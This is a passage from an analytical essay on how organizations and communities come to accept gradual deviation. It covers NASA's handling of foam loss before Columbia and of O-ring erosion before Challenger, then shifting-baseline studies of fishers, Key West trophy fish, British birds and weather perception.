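After the seventh flight, STS-7, in June 1983, photographs showed that a 19-by-12-inch piece of the left ramp was missing. Managers closed the anomaly once technicians repaired the orbiter's tiles, and the paperwork for the next flight did not mention correcting the cause. In 1990, reviewers began calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning something to repair between flights. In March 1992, NASA for the first time launched a shuttle with the previous flight's foam anomaly still open.

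That June, STS-50 lost a piece of the ramp about 26 by 10 inches and landed with the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed the matter by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", and another by writing that foam loss was not a flight or safety issue. NASA's definition of an accepted risk required the circumstances behind it to be unlikely to recur, and "no safety-of-flight issue" meant there was no threat. Foam loss didn't fit either definition well, because it kept happening and nobody had shown it was harmless.

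By 1993, reviewers were closing foam anomalies as "in-family", NASA's term for a problem it had previously experienced, analysed and understood. NASA had seen many foam anomalies but was still unsure what caused them. Engineers drilled small holes to let trapped gas escape, but the Board's later tests suggested that other mechanisms might be responsible.

NASA still reacted to unusually heavy damage. Columbia came back from STS-87 in November 1997 with 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch. Engineers compared this with 71 similar flights and declared it "out-of-family". They found that a new chemical used to make the foam had caused it to come off earlier in the ascent than usual, and they spent nine flights testing changes to the tank. Managers then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Board points out that the changes had only returned shedding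 to its previous level.

The alarm worked in this case, but engineers had compared the damage with the fleet's usual damage instead of with the design rule. With a limit set that way, damage could violate the design requirements on every flight without anyone having to act. Apart from a few bad flights, the damage stayed fairly constant over the shuttle's lifetime. The accepted standard changed much more, as it did for erosion in the boosters' field joints.

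### The decision after STS-112

On October 7, 2002, during the launch of STS-112, a piece of the left bipod ramp about 4 by 5 by 12 inches hit one of the boosters. It left a gouge four inches wide and three inches deep in the booster's insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording an In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had done for every earlier bipod loss it had noticed. At a meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, NASA decided not to record one and instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction.

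NASA could launch the next mission before completing the action to explain the foam loss. The explanation was due on December 5, but STS-113 was planned for November 10. Managers later moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight, STS-107, so NASA flew two missions before anyone had to explain the foam loss.

At the readiness review for STS-113, the tank project's manager, Jerry Smelser, presented reasons to keep flying. He said that foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue, the ramp's design had not changed, experienced workers had built it, and the probability of losing foam was the same as before. In fact, the design had changed. The probability may have been the same, but that would also be true of a risk that had always been high.

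NASA's headquarters safety office also presented an estimate, based on 61 flights, that the chance of not losing foam from the same area was 99%. The estimate left out three earlier losses that NASA knew about and treated the two ramps as equally likely to shed foam, though nobody had ever seen the right one do so. The Board later counted seven losses on 72 flights, which puts the chance of a loss at about 10%.

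Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, did question the tank project's reasoning at the review, and the participants agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". The new label was more cautious, but they still approved the flight with the tank unchanged. Similarly, in 1982 NASA stopped counting on the second O-ring in its official classification but kept flying the same joint.

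Because the STS-112 foam loss was classified only as an action, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at the review for Columbia's flight, and the review documents contain no discussion of it.

### The requests for images

Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. The next day, analysts noticed on film that a large piece of debris had struck its left wing about 82 seconds after liftoff. The Board later estimated the piece's volume at about 1,200 cubic inches, five times that of the piece from STS-112. The Columbia debris had been moving at around 500 miles per hour. None of the cameras had a clear view of the impact, so Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked a shuttle manager to seek military images of the wing in orbit.

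NASA and its contractors set up a Debris Assessment Team to work out the damage. On January 21, a contractor's manager passed on the team's interest in images. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team, also emailed the engineering directorate, asking, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

By then, two managers had contacted the Defense Department. On January 22, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for images. They said no. She did not ask the engineers who were analysing the strike. NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

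When the engineers heard about this, they understood that they would have to show a "mandatory need" for the images. They wanted the images to find out how bad the damage was, but now had to show that it was bad enough to justify getting them. The Board called this a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but he showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. He later said he had not wanted to go around the chain of command.

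Without images, the team relied on a mathematical model called Crater. Boeing had checked it against debris of up to three cubic inches, and the piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tiles' tougher bottom layer. For the RCC panels, they used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees, and in one scenario the debris hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers decided that it would not penetrate. In a test after the accident, investigators fired a block of foam at an RCC panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

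On January 24, the Mission Management Team heard a spoken summary of the analysis. The speaker mentioned great uncertainty but reported no safety-of-flight issue, and Ham checked that it would be "a turnaround issue only". The official minutes left out the discussion.

NASA had responded differently to a debris strike in December 1988. On the second day of STS-27R, Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the orbiter with a camera on its robotic arm. The orbiter turned out to have 707 hits and a missing tile, and the mission commander believed only a thick aluminium plate behind the gap had prevented a burn-through. Columbia had no arm on its last flight, so an astronaut would have needed a spacewalk to see the damaged area. Ham also said little could be done about any damage. At the Board's request, NASA later studied an emergency repair and a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis, and the Board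 thought such efforts might have saved the crew.

### Why a second case matters

The Board adopted Vaughan's term. *History As Cause* (2003), chapter 8 of its report, discusses the O-ring and foam decisions together as normalization of deviance. The Board also shared her view that the causes lay in the organization and the political pressures on it. It warned that replacing the people involved would not solve NASA's problems, and assigned part of the responsibility to the White House and Congress.

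Columbia is useful evidence because, after Challenger, NASA had redesigned the booster joint, replaced managers and set up a new safety office at headquarters. The foam problem involved a different part of the shuttle and mostly different people. If a few reckless managers had caused the Challenger accident, there would be little reason to expect a similar pattern 17 years later. Yet NASA again had a strict original rule, an early violation that worried people, many safe landings, and later reviews that relied on those landings. In chapter 7 of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes a "pattern of acceptance" that tolerated foam problems without enough engineering justification.

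The two cases are not independent, however, because they involve the same agency, the same vehicle and many of the same political pressures. Vaughan testified before the Board, joined its staff and drafted chapter 8, so the Board's agreement with her is weaker support than it would be from investigators who had never read her work. Investigators also studied both histories because they had ended in disaster. Together, the two cases are good evidence that the pattern can survive a change of managers, but they don't show how often it leads to an accident.

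The Columbia case also fits Vaughan's theory less well. She stressed that the people who launched Challenger had followed the rules, but the Board found that NASA had not followed its own requirements on foam, and that the decision to downgrade the STS-112 loss was inconsistent with earlier practice. Three other explanations compete with at least parts of hers.

### Pressure and power

The simplest explanation is that managers knew enough to stop the launch but went ahead to keep to the schedule. Roger Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that on the night before the Challenger launch, engineers were required to prove that flying was unsafe. During a break in that night's teleconference, a senior executive at Thiokol told its vice president of engineering to put on his management hat. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation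 to launch, so his superior in Utah signed it.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued, in the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents*, that talk of culture can hide what happened that night. In his account, the engineers still saw the cold as abnormal and objected, but people with more power overruled them.

NASA's leaders had also weakened the safety program whose staff might have challenged them. *The Silent Safety Program*, a chapter of the report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes a 1983 rule change that ended the requirement to report most booster problems and trends to the shuttle program office in Houston. NASA made the change to streamline reporting once it considered the shuttle operational. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of his time on shuttle reliability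 and related work, and another spent a tenth. If managers didn't know how serious the O-ring problem was, that was partly because they had chosen to assign so few people to finding out.

Schedule pressure is also well documented in the Columbia case. In 2001, NASA was trying to regain the trust of the White House and Congress after the International Space Station had run late and over budget. It focused on launching a section of the station called Node 2 on February 19, 2004, and headquarters gave managers a screen saver that counted down to that date. NASA had to launch ten missions in less than 16 months to meet it, and by December 2002 the schedule had no slack left. Workers described the pressure to the Board, which believed them over the senior managers who denied it.

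Perhaps the most damaging evidence is an email Ham sent to Dittemore during Columbia's flight. She had attended the review that approved flying after STS-112, and she wrote of the argument for flying, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The Board found that most of her questions about the strike concerned its implications for the next mission.

However, the Node 2 deadline does not fit the dates well as the whole explanation. Reviewers were already calling foam a turnaround issue in 1990 and in-family in 1993, years before NASA chose the deadline. NASA was under other pressures then, but the deadline can help explain only the last steps, such as the decision to treat the STS-112 foam loss as an action.

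The emails also suggest that managers underestimated the danger. On January 22, Ham asked whether the foam's low density meant that it could never cause serious damage. Lambert Austin, who managed the integration of the shuttle's parts, answered "NO" and explained that debris could cause the loss of an orbiter. Calvin Schomburg, whom managers regarded as a tile expert, wrote that a large enough piece could cause burn-through at 200 to 400 tile locations. But he expected only a shallow gouge this time, based on two or three earlier hits by pieces of similar size. So the managers knew that foam could destroy an orbiter but believed that this piece had not done fatal damage. Schedule pressure alone can't easily explain that belief, since losing Columbia would have ruined the schedule.

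Vaughan's theory does include power, but mainly at an earlier stage, when budgets and launch rates shaped what engineers saw as normal. Her theory also fits the fact that Thiokol's engineers had approved many flights with damaged O-rings before anyone overruled them.

Her explanation seems to me to account for the gradual acceptance of erosion and foam better than a simple choice of schedule over safety does. Power better explains the final days of both missions. Rocha had not normalized the foam strike, and he kept his strongest objection to himself because of the chain of command. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* combine the two ideas in a passage where the Board wrote that schedule pressure had made managers more willing to accept substandard performance, on the grounds that earlier flights had succeeded.

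### What the data already showed

Another explanation is that NASA and its contractors reasoned badly from the data they had. Richard Feynman argued this in Appendix F of the Rogers Commission's report. One of his examples was the claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail.

Feynman compared the erosion to a crack in a bridge beam. If engineers design a bridge to carry a certain load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the design has failed. The bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because a safety factor allows for unexpected loads and flaws in the material, and can't be calculated from how much of a cracked beam is left. In a passage that the Columbia board quotes, he wrote that erosion was "not something from which safety can be inferred".

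He also asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to fail. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000.

A run of safe flights could not have settled the matter. Suppose that foam had a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle on each launch, and that the flights were independent. The chance of 112 flights without a loss would still be

0.99^112 ≈ 0.32.

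So even with a risk that high, a record as good as NASA's before Columbia's last flight would occur about a third of the time. Only 24 shuttle flights came before Challenger's last one. If each had carried a 5% risk, the chance of completing all of them safely would have been about 29%.

NASA also had data on O-ring damage and temperature, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident plotted in two graphs. The first includes only the flights with damaged O-rings, and damage seems to occur at almost any temperature between 53 and 75°F. The second adds the flights without damage and shows that damage was more common at lower temperatures. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights before the accident, and seven of these had heat damage in a field joint. The seven included all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below and three of the 19 warmer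 flights.

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855 ≈ 0.4%.

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k flights from n. The result makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is, because someone looking for a pattern could have divided the flights at a different temperature. Still, an engineer could have done the calculation by hand the night before the launch.

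Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley carried out a fuller analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), using only data from before the accident. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how a probability changes with some other quantity. Each flight had six field joints and therefore six primary O-rings. If p(t) is the probability of heat damage to any one of these rings at a joint temperature of t degrees Fahrenheit, their estimate was

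log[ p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ] = 5.085 − 0.1156t.

According to this equation, a ring has a 2.7% chance of damage at 75°F and a 26% chance at 53°F. At 31°F, the joint temperature at Challenger's launch, the chance is 82%, so about five of the six rings would be damaged.

A damaged ring can still seal, so Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley then estimated the probability of each further step toward a catastrophic leak. They estimated that a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F had a probability of at least 13%. Waiting until the joint reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

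These figures are less certain than they look, because the coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer than Challenger's and the estimate assumes that the same curve continues far beyond the data. The later steps also rely on very few observations. Even without an exact probability, though, people could see that the launch was outside NASA's experience and that the known trend pointed toward danger.

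Vaughan accepts that the engineers' analysis was poor, but she says we still need to know why skilled people failed to make such a simple comparison. A group that has already decided it understands a problem has little reason to collect data on the flights without damage. Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, told the Presidential Commission that once someone put the O-ring data together properly, it "just jumps off the page at you". The Commission found that nobody had done a trend analysis.

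Another explanation is that NASA had too few people with the time and training to analyze the temperature data. An organization can miss a pattern through neglect, without coming to accept deviations as normal. In this case, I don't think the evidence clearly favours Vaughan's explanation over the staffing explanation.

The Columbia case supports her argument better because the engineers ran a calculation, got an alarming answer and explained it away using experience with much smaller debris. They had some reason to, since Crater's predictions had been conservative within its tested range, but better analysis would have helped only if they and their managers had been willing to believe it. Something similar had happened with the O-rings. In February 1985, a review at Marshall projected maximum erosion of 0.070 inch on a primary ring in the nozzle joint. Two months later, a primary nozzle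 ring on flight 51-B eroded by 0.171 inch, and NASA kept flying. The Presidential Commission calculated that an error of the same proportion in a field joint would mean erosion of 0.225 inch, most of the way through a ring about a quarter of an inch thick.

### Hindsight

Everything described so far is easier to see now that we know which part failed. In *The Golem at Large* (1998), the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch argue that popular accounts of Challenger make the evidence look much clearer than it was at the time. They discuss Feynman's demonstration, in which he put a piece of O-ring rubber in ice water to show that cold made it stiff. The engineers already knew this but didn't know whether the stiffness would stop a real joint from sealing, and the demonstration couldn't settle that question.

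John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, makes a more general version of the argument in *737-Cabriolet* (2011), which discusses an airliner that lost part of its roof in flight in 1988. No test can reproduce every condition in which a machine will operate, so engineers must rely on theories and judgments that may be wrong. Downer calls a failure an "epistemic accident" if it happens because a reasonable belief about the technology turns out to be false. Such accidents can happen even if nobody has been careless. Afterwards, investigators will usually find some earlier oddity that looks like a warning.

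*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of the Marshall history *Power to Explore*, applies similar reasoning to the boosters. It argues that the investigations "tended to read history backwards" and ignored evidence in the joint's favour. In the 1977 pressure test that first worried some engineers, Thiokol put the same seals through 20 pressure cycles, and they leaked only in the last few. The company blamed the leaks on the repeated cycles. It also fired seven full-size motors on the ground without a leak before the first shuttle flight. Marshall's managers said they gave these successes more weight than the bad results from parts of the pressure tests.

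After a flight in March 1992, inspectors found two gouges in an RCC panel on the wing of Atlantis. Laboratory tests found stainless steel, aluminium and titanium in the damage, and NASA had concluded that orbital debris was the most likely cause. The Board did not claim that foam had caused it. Readers who know how Columbia was lost are still likely to see the gouges as a missed warning about foam.

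The best risk estimate before the accident was also fairly reassuring. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that tile failures would destroy an orbiter on about one flight in 1,000. Debris accounted for about 40% of that risk, or one loss in 2,500 flights. At that rate, the chance of debris destroying an orbiter this way in 113 flights would be about 4%. The estimate did not cover the RCC panels, where Columbia's fatal damage occurred. A manager who had read the study could reasonably have thought NASA had more urgent dangers.

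Vaughan agrees with much of this, and Collins and Pinch draw on her research. Collins and Pinch disagree with her mainly about whether "deviance" is a helpful name for what happened. If every complex machine has departures that engineers study and accept, the word may only mark the ones that later led to deaths.

That criticism goes too far in these two cases. NASA wrote its rule against debris before the shuttle flew, and Thiokol designed the joint on the assumption that hot gas would not reach the rings, so we can recognize foam strikes and erosion as departures without knowing about the accidents. People also raised concerns at the time. In 1980, a NASA review committee recommended test firings of the booster at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. NASA didn't carry out the recommended tests before the first flight because its managers believed earlier tests had shown the seals to be effective.

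The hindsight argument is much stronger against the claim that accepting these departures was obviously reckless. To judge whether it was, we would need to know how many similar problems NASA accepted on other parts, and how many of those turned out to be harmless. If NASA accepted hundreds, grounding the fleet for each would have meant hardly flying.

### Records that would separate the explanations

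Most of the surviving evidence fits more than one explanation, because a signed approval looks much the same whether the signer was confident, worried about a delay or poor at statistics. A better record would include each person's estimate of the risk, recorded privately before each meeting. If managers were knowingly trading safety for the schedule, their private estimates would stay high while they approved the flights. If they were normalizing the problem, their estimates would fall after each safe landing, and so would those of engineers who had nothing to gain from a launch.

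The record would also need to include how much slack the schedule had at each decision, so that investigators could compare similar deviations in busy and quiet periods. If NASA accepted foam loss just as readily with months to spare, deadline pressure would be a poor explanation.

To test the bad-analysis explanation, investigators would have to know which calculations the decision makers had seen. We can't learn from the Challenger teleconference what managers would have done with a graph of all 23 flights, because nobody showed them one. Cases in which decision makers did see a correct and worrying analysis would be informative. If they usually stopped and fixed the problem, better statistics might have been enough to prevent the accidents.

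Testing the hindsight explanation requires a complete list of departures, including those on parts that never failed. Engineers who did not know the outcomes could read the files and pick out the most dangerous departures. If they chose the O-rings and the foam far more often than chance, the warnings were visible at the time. Some of the engineers should see the original design requirements, while others see only the previous flight's approval. If those with the original requirements rejected many more departures, that would be direct evidence that the moving baseline had affected judgment.

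NASA's anomaly files contain some of the material for such a study. But the Board's list of 14 flights with serious tile damage or foam loss would not be a suitable sample, because its investigators already suspected the foam when they chose those flights.

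## The case for shifting baselines: fisheries and ecological memory

NASA kept its original design requirements on file, so anyone who doubted the current limit on foam loss or O-ring erosion could have looked up the original. Fisheries scientists often have no equivalent record, because people fished most coasts long before anyone surveyed the stocks, and those who remember the early catches retire and die. Daniel Pauly's term "shifting baseline syndrome" describes how a group's standards can drift under these conditions.

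### Pauly's essay

Pauly set out the idea in a one-page 1995 essay, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries", in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists uses the size and mix of fish stocks at the start of their careers as the baseline. By the time the next generation arrives, the stocks have shrunk further, and the smaller stocks become the new baseline. Every scientist may correctly measure the decline during their own career, and the profession can still lose track of the total decline.

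Suppose a stock falls by 40% over each of three successive careers. What remains is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22,

or 22% of the original, although nobody has seen a loss of more than 40%. In a later essay for The Solutions Journal, Pauly wrote that only by combining the declines that successive generations noted can we appreciate the full loss.

Old accounts could supply the missing part, but Pauly complained that his colleagues dismissed them as anecdotes. One of his examples came from a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel in the 1920s in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets, which annoyed him because he had no market for them. Bluefin later disappeared from the area, and a scientist who began work after that would have had no reason to think they had ever been there. Pauly contrasted fisheries science with astronomy,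 where researchers use ancient reports of sunspots and comets. Years later, in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, he again said that many fisheries scientists regard information about the past as anecdotal.

In *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) found that H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official, had noticed the pattern before Pauly. In 1903 Dannevig reported how fishers answered when asked whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off. Their answers changed gradually with age, and he took this as a sign of how matters were "drifting". But Pauly's version is the one that spread, and by March 2023 other publications had cited his one-page paper 1,560 times.

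### What a late baseline does to a catch target

Fisheries managers often set targets as a fraction of the stock that would exist without fishing, so a mistake about that quantity carries over into the amount of fish they try to keep in the sea. A standard textbook model shows how. If B is the weight of fish in the stock, K is the weight that the stock would reach without fishing, and r is its maximum growth rate, the stock adds each year

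growth = rB(1 − B/K).

Boats can catch this amount every year without shrinking the stock. The amount is largest when B is half of K, so managers who want the biggest lasting catch aim to keep the stock at half its unfished size.

A stock with a carrying capacity (K) of 1,000,000 tonnes and an intrinsic growth rate (r) of 0.2 a year supports its largest sustainable catch, 50,000 tonnes a year, when it is kept at 500,000 tonnes. If surveys began only after fishing had cut the stock to 400,000 tonnes, and scientists took this figure for the unfished state, they would aim for 200,000 tonnes. At that level the stock supports a catch of 32,000 tonnes a year, about a third less than it could. The official records would show the stock exactly on target, even though only a fifth of the original fish were left.

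Real stock assessments are more sophisticated than this. Scientists estimate K from catches and surveys over many years, and a stock held at 200,000 tonnes would grow faster than the mistaken model predicted, which might eventually make someone suspicious. But the estimates depend heavily on how far back the data go. Pauly says that in many cases the law requires managers to rebuild a stock to its level of, say, 20 years earlier, when it was already depleted compared with 50 years earlier.

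Older records have changed some of these calculations. For snapper in eastern Australia, researchers reconstructed catches from up to 60 years before the existing assessment's starting date, and the modellers moved that date back. For cod in the Baltic Sea, estimates from before the Second World War indicated larger stocks under light fishing, and managers came to include these estimates in their reference points. Alleway and colleagues list both cases, along with a third in which people had forgotten a whole habitat. Oyster reefs were once extensive along southern Australia, but their near-total loss was unknown until researchers went through historical records. Governments and private donors then paid for restoration, with more than 40 projects due across five states by 2023.

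### Two kinds of forgetting

Pauly offered an argument and some examples, but he did not measure anyone's baseline. In 2009 the conservation scientist Sarah Papworth and colleagues set out what a measurement would have to show. They distinguished two ways knowledge of the past can disappear. In generational amnesia, older people know about earlier conditions but younger people never learn of them. In personal amnesia, people forget what they saw and come to believe things were always as they are now.

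Their test requires evidence that the animals or plants really changed, and the changes that people report must be consistent with that evidence. If younger or less experienced people then give a different account from older ones, generational amnesia may be at work. If age makes no difference and people believe that conditions were the same in the past as they are now, personal amnesia is the more likely explanation.

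Without the first condition, a researcher could mistake nostalgia for accurate memory. Older people in many places say that things used to be better, so an interviewer who recorded only the difference between older and younger people's accounts would find the "syndrome" even where nothing had declined.

In the first careful attempt, Papworth and colleagues applied the test to two sets of interviews and got mixed results. Hunters in two villages in Gabon, who described changes in the animals they hunted, did not show the syndrome. Residents of a village in Yorkshire, England, who described changes in local birds, showed signs of both kinds of amnesia.

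### Fishers of different ages

The best-known measurement came four years earlier, from the Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over about 60 years. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues surveyed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. The oldest group named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and about four times as many fishing sites that had once been productive. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realized that large species had ever been common, even though people who had caught them were still alive.

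Older fishers' best days would be better than younger fishers' even if the stock had never changed, because someone who has fished for 40 years has had more chances of an exceptional day than someone who has fished for five. This could account for part of the 25-fold difference, but hardly all of it. Counts of depleted species have a similar weakness, because a longer career gives a fisher more time to see species decline.

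The same problem affects a study of Mediterranean fishers. *Fishers’ knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea* reports that novices named an average of 2.5 depleted commercial species, experienced fishers 3.7 and veterans 5.4. For sea-floor invertebrates, such as starfish and sponges, the averages were 0.6, 3.1 and 3.9. But experience accounted for only about 17% of the variation in the number of species named, so fishers with equally long careers evidently gave quite different answers.

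Young fishers' beliefs about a species they rarely catch provide better evidence. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes a case among beach-seine fishers, who haul nets in from the shore, at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil. Among the older fishers, 73% said that fishing had depleted a certain shark, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. The paper also reports that species once used only as bait had become main targets. The beginners' belief about the shark's past contradicts the older fishers' experience, which is much closer to what Pauly described than a shorter list of losses is.

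Ordinary catch statistics can hide such a decline. In a lagoon system at Magdalena Bay in northwestern Mexico, catches of grouper and other large fish rose by 225% in 13 years. Yet according to *An interdisciplinary approach*, the heaviest fish that fishers recalled catching had become 57% lighter over four decades. Only fishers over 55 perceived a drastic fall in the population. Catches can rise because more boats go out or they work new grounds, so someone looking only at recent totals might have concluded that the fish were doing well.

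### The trophy boards of Key West

Photographs avoid the problem of memory. Two charter boat companies in Key West, Florida, have long hung the largest fish from each reef trip on a display board, and a local photographer took pictures of these displays from 1956 to 1985. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured 865 fish in his pictures, using the unchanged height of the board for scale. In 2007 she photographed 410 fish on the same companies' boards.

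The average trophy fish had shrunk from 91.7 to 42.4 centimetres, and its estimated weight had fallen 88%, from 19.9 to 2.3 kilograms. In the late 1950s, large groupers made up a quarter of the fish on the boards and two thirds of their weight. By 2007, 72% of the fish were snappers, most of them less than 40 centimetres long.

The average size fell mainly because small species had replaced large ones. Most kinds of fish had not become smaller, although sharks shrank by more than half (based on only 16 sharks at the start and 12 at the end). Regulation explains part of the change, since authorities had banned the harvest of two large groupers, in 1990 and 1997, and passengers could no longer display them. When McClenachan left out all prohibited species, the decline was smaller but still statistically significant.

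She also recorded the prices advertised in the pictures. Adjusted for inflation, a day's fishing cost between $40 and $48 throughout the half century, with no significant trend. Government surveys from 1982 to 2006 found no significant change in the number of trips or passengers per trip. McClenachan infers that the baseline of recreational fishers had shifted, so they were content with fish their predecessors would have thrown on the pile below the board.

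The photographs are excellent evidence that the fish changed, which is the first half of Papworth's test. The prices are much weaker evidence about the passengers' baselines. Nobody asked passengers what they expected to catch or what they thought people used to catch there. Tourists may also be paying mostly for a day on the water, so a passenger could know about the giant groupers of the 1950s and still think $45 was a fair price in 2007.

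### Birds, and the people who manage them

British bird surveys record how numbers have changed, so both halves of the test can be checked. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) used online questionnaires to ask the public about ten UK species and compared the answers with the biological record. The abundance people treated as a baseline appeared to shift with each generation. A few participants instead showed personal amnesia, meaning they had a good grasp of how common the birds were now but remembered no change.

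The study also found that for two of the three most threatened species, the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants were more likely to know about the decline and to support conservation, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). The pattern did not appear for the third, the cuckoo. The link between knowledge and support is a correlation, and older people may care more about garden birds for other reasons.

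All these studies concern fishers or the general public, whereas Pauly's claim was about professionals. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) studied a group much closer to the one he described. The researchers interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who monitored birds, managed them or set targets for them across England. They asked each person about the current, maximum and target abundance of six species, and compared the answers by level of experience. Experience had no significant effect on any of the three answers for any species.

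A null result from 44 people could simply mean that the sample was too small. The researchers checked this and concluded that any effect a larger sample revealed would have been too small to make much practical difference. They did find that experience influenced how urgently people thought some of the species needed conserving. For one species the pattern suggested a "lifting baseline", in which newcomers take a higher abundance as normal because the species has become more common.

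Bird managers may differ from fishers because they work with written counts that go back further than their own careers, so a newcomer can learn the old numbers quickly. The study did not test this explanation, and England's birds are unusually well recorded, so the result may not carry over to managers with poorer data. Still, the result is a serious problem for the strong version of Pauly's claim, in which experts' standards slide simply because one generation replaces another. It also suggests that staff turnover alone need not move the baseline in an organization that keeps good records and uses them.

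### How fast unusual weather becomes ordinary

Generational change is slow, but an AI operator may replace its baseline several times in a year. Research on weather suggests that the same people's reference point can also shift within a few years.

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used more than 2 billion Twitter posts to study how often people in the continental United States discussed the weather. Because temperatures had changed at different speeds in different counties and at different times of year, the researchers could compare places where a given temperature was still rare with places where it had become common. People posted more about weather that was unusual for their area, but the effect faded within a few years if the same temperatures kept recurring. The baseline that best fitted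 the posts was the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier, not the longer historical record.

A baseline this recent can hide a very large change. Suppose that temperatures rise steadily by w degrees a year and that people compare each year with the average of the period from two to eight years before. That average is centred five years back, so each new year exceeds it by

gap = 5w.

If temperatures rise by 0.03°C a year, the gap from the moving baseline is 0.15°C, and it is still 0.15°C fifty years later, when total warming has reached 1.5°C. In a more detailed calculation with climate models, Moore and colleagues found that anomalies measured against the moving baseline would stay small, and not clearly distinguishable from zero, throughout the century.

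Whether people had forgotten the earlier temperatures is less clear. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of the posts, and extreme temperatures still made people unhappier after they had stopped mentioning them. A person in a hot county may remember cooler summers and still not bother to post about the tenth heatwave. In that case, the person notices the departure from the old baseline but is used to it, which is closer to Vaughan's engineers than to Pauly's scientists. Laboratory experiments on gradual change are better suited to distinguishing forgetting from familiarity. As Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out, the study doesn't establish that the fading interest affects what people believe about climate change. Those beliefs also depend partly on factors such as political orientation.

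### How far to trust recollection

Much of the evidence from fisheries depends on what people say they remember. They may recall the best days and forget the ordinary ones, or blame overfishing for a loss that had another cause. Older fishers may also have reasons to describe the past favourably, such as resentment of newcomers or new rules.

Researchers have responded by checking recollections against records made at the time. *Telling the same story* compared fishers' accounts with landing data in a long-established Brazilian fishing village. Both showed large, valuable species declining and cheaper, more abundant ones taking their place. One standard indicator, the average position of the landed fish in the food chain, did not fall, so anyone who relied on it alone would have missed the change.

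People who agree on the direction of a change may still misremember its size. Because of personal amnesia, old people's memories can understate a loss as well as exaggerate it. A survey that uses the oldest generation's memories as its standard may therefore be using a baseline that has already moved.

*Fishers' Perceptions of Fishing Dynamics and Socio-environmental Threats in Coastal Protected Areas*, a study from northeastern Brazil, warns against treating perceptions as knowledge. Two fishers may know the same facts about a stock but judge its condition differently because they have different livelihoods or expectations. Some of the gaps between generations in the interviews could therefore be disagreements about what counts as a serious decline. This objection has some force for questions such as whether a species is depleted, but little for the belief that a shark was always rare, which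 is a factual claim that records can contradict.

Alleway and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Pauly's idea, concede less. They accept that people's baselines vary over time but think there is little empirical evidence about why whole groups shift together without noticing. That seems fair, because the studies of fishers show differences between generations at one moment, and none of those described here followed a group for decades to track changes in its baseline.

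### Which past should count

Even a perfect record would not settle which date to use as the baseline. The Key West photographs begin in 1956, but companies had fished for reef sharks there in the 1930s and 1940s and for large groupers since at least the 1880s. McClenachan accepts that the reefs were already disturbed by the 1950s. The photographs start far too late to show the reef before any fishing, though they may start too early if the baseline should be a reef that a modern town can live beside.

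Choosing between these is partly a value judgement. In the Oceana conversation, the British writer George Monbiot described his country's sheep-grazed hills as a ruined ecosystem that conservationists have mistaken for a natural one. A farmer whose family has grazed those hills for generations could accept everything Monbiot says about the lost birds and insects and still want to keep the landscape, because the two disagree about what the hills are for.

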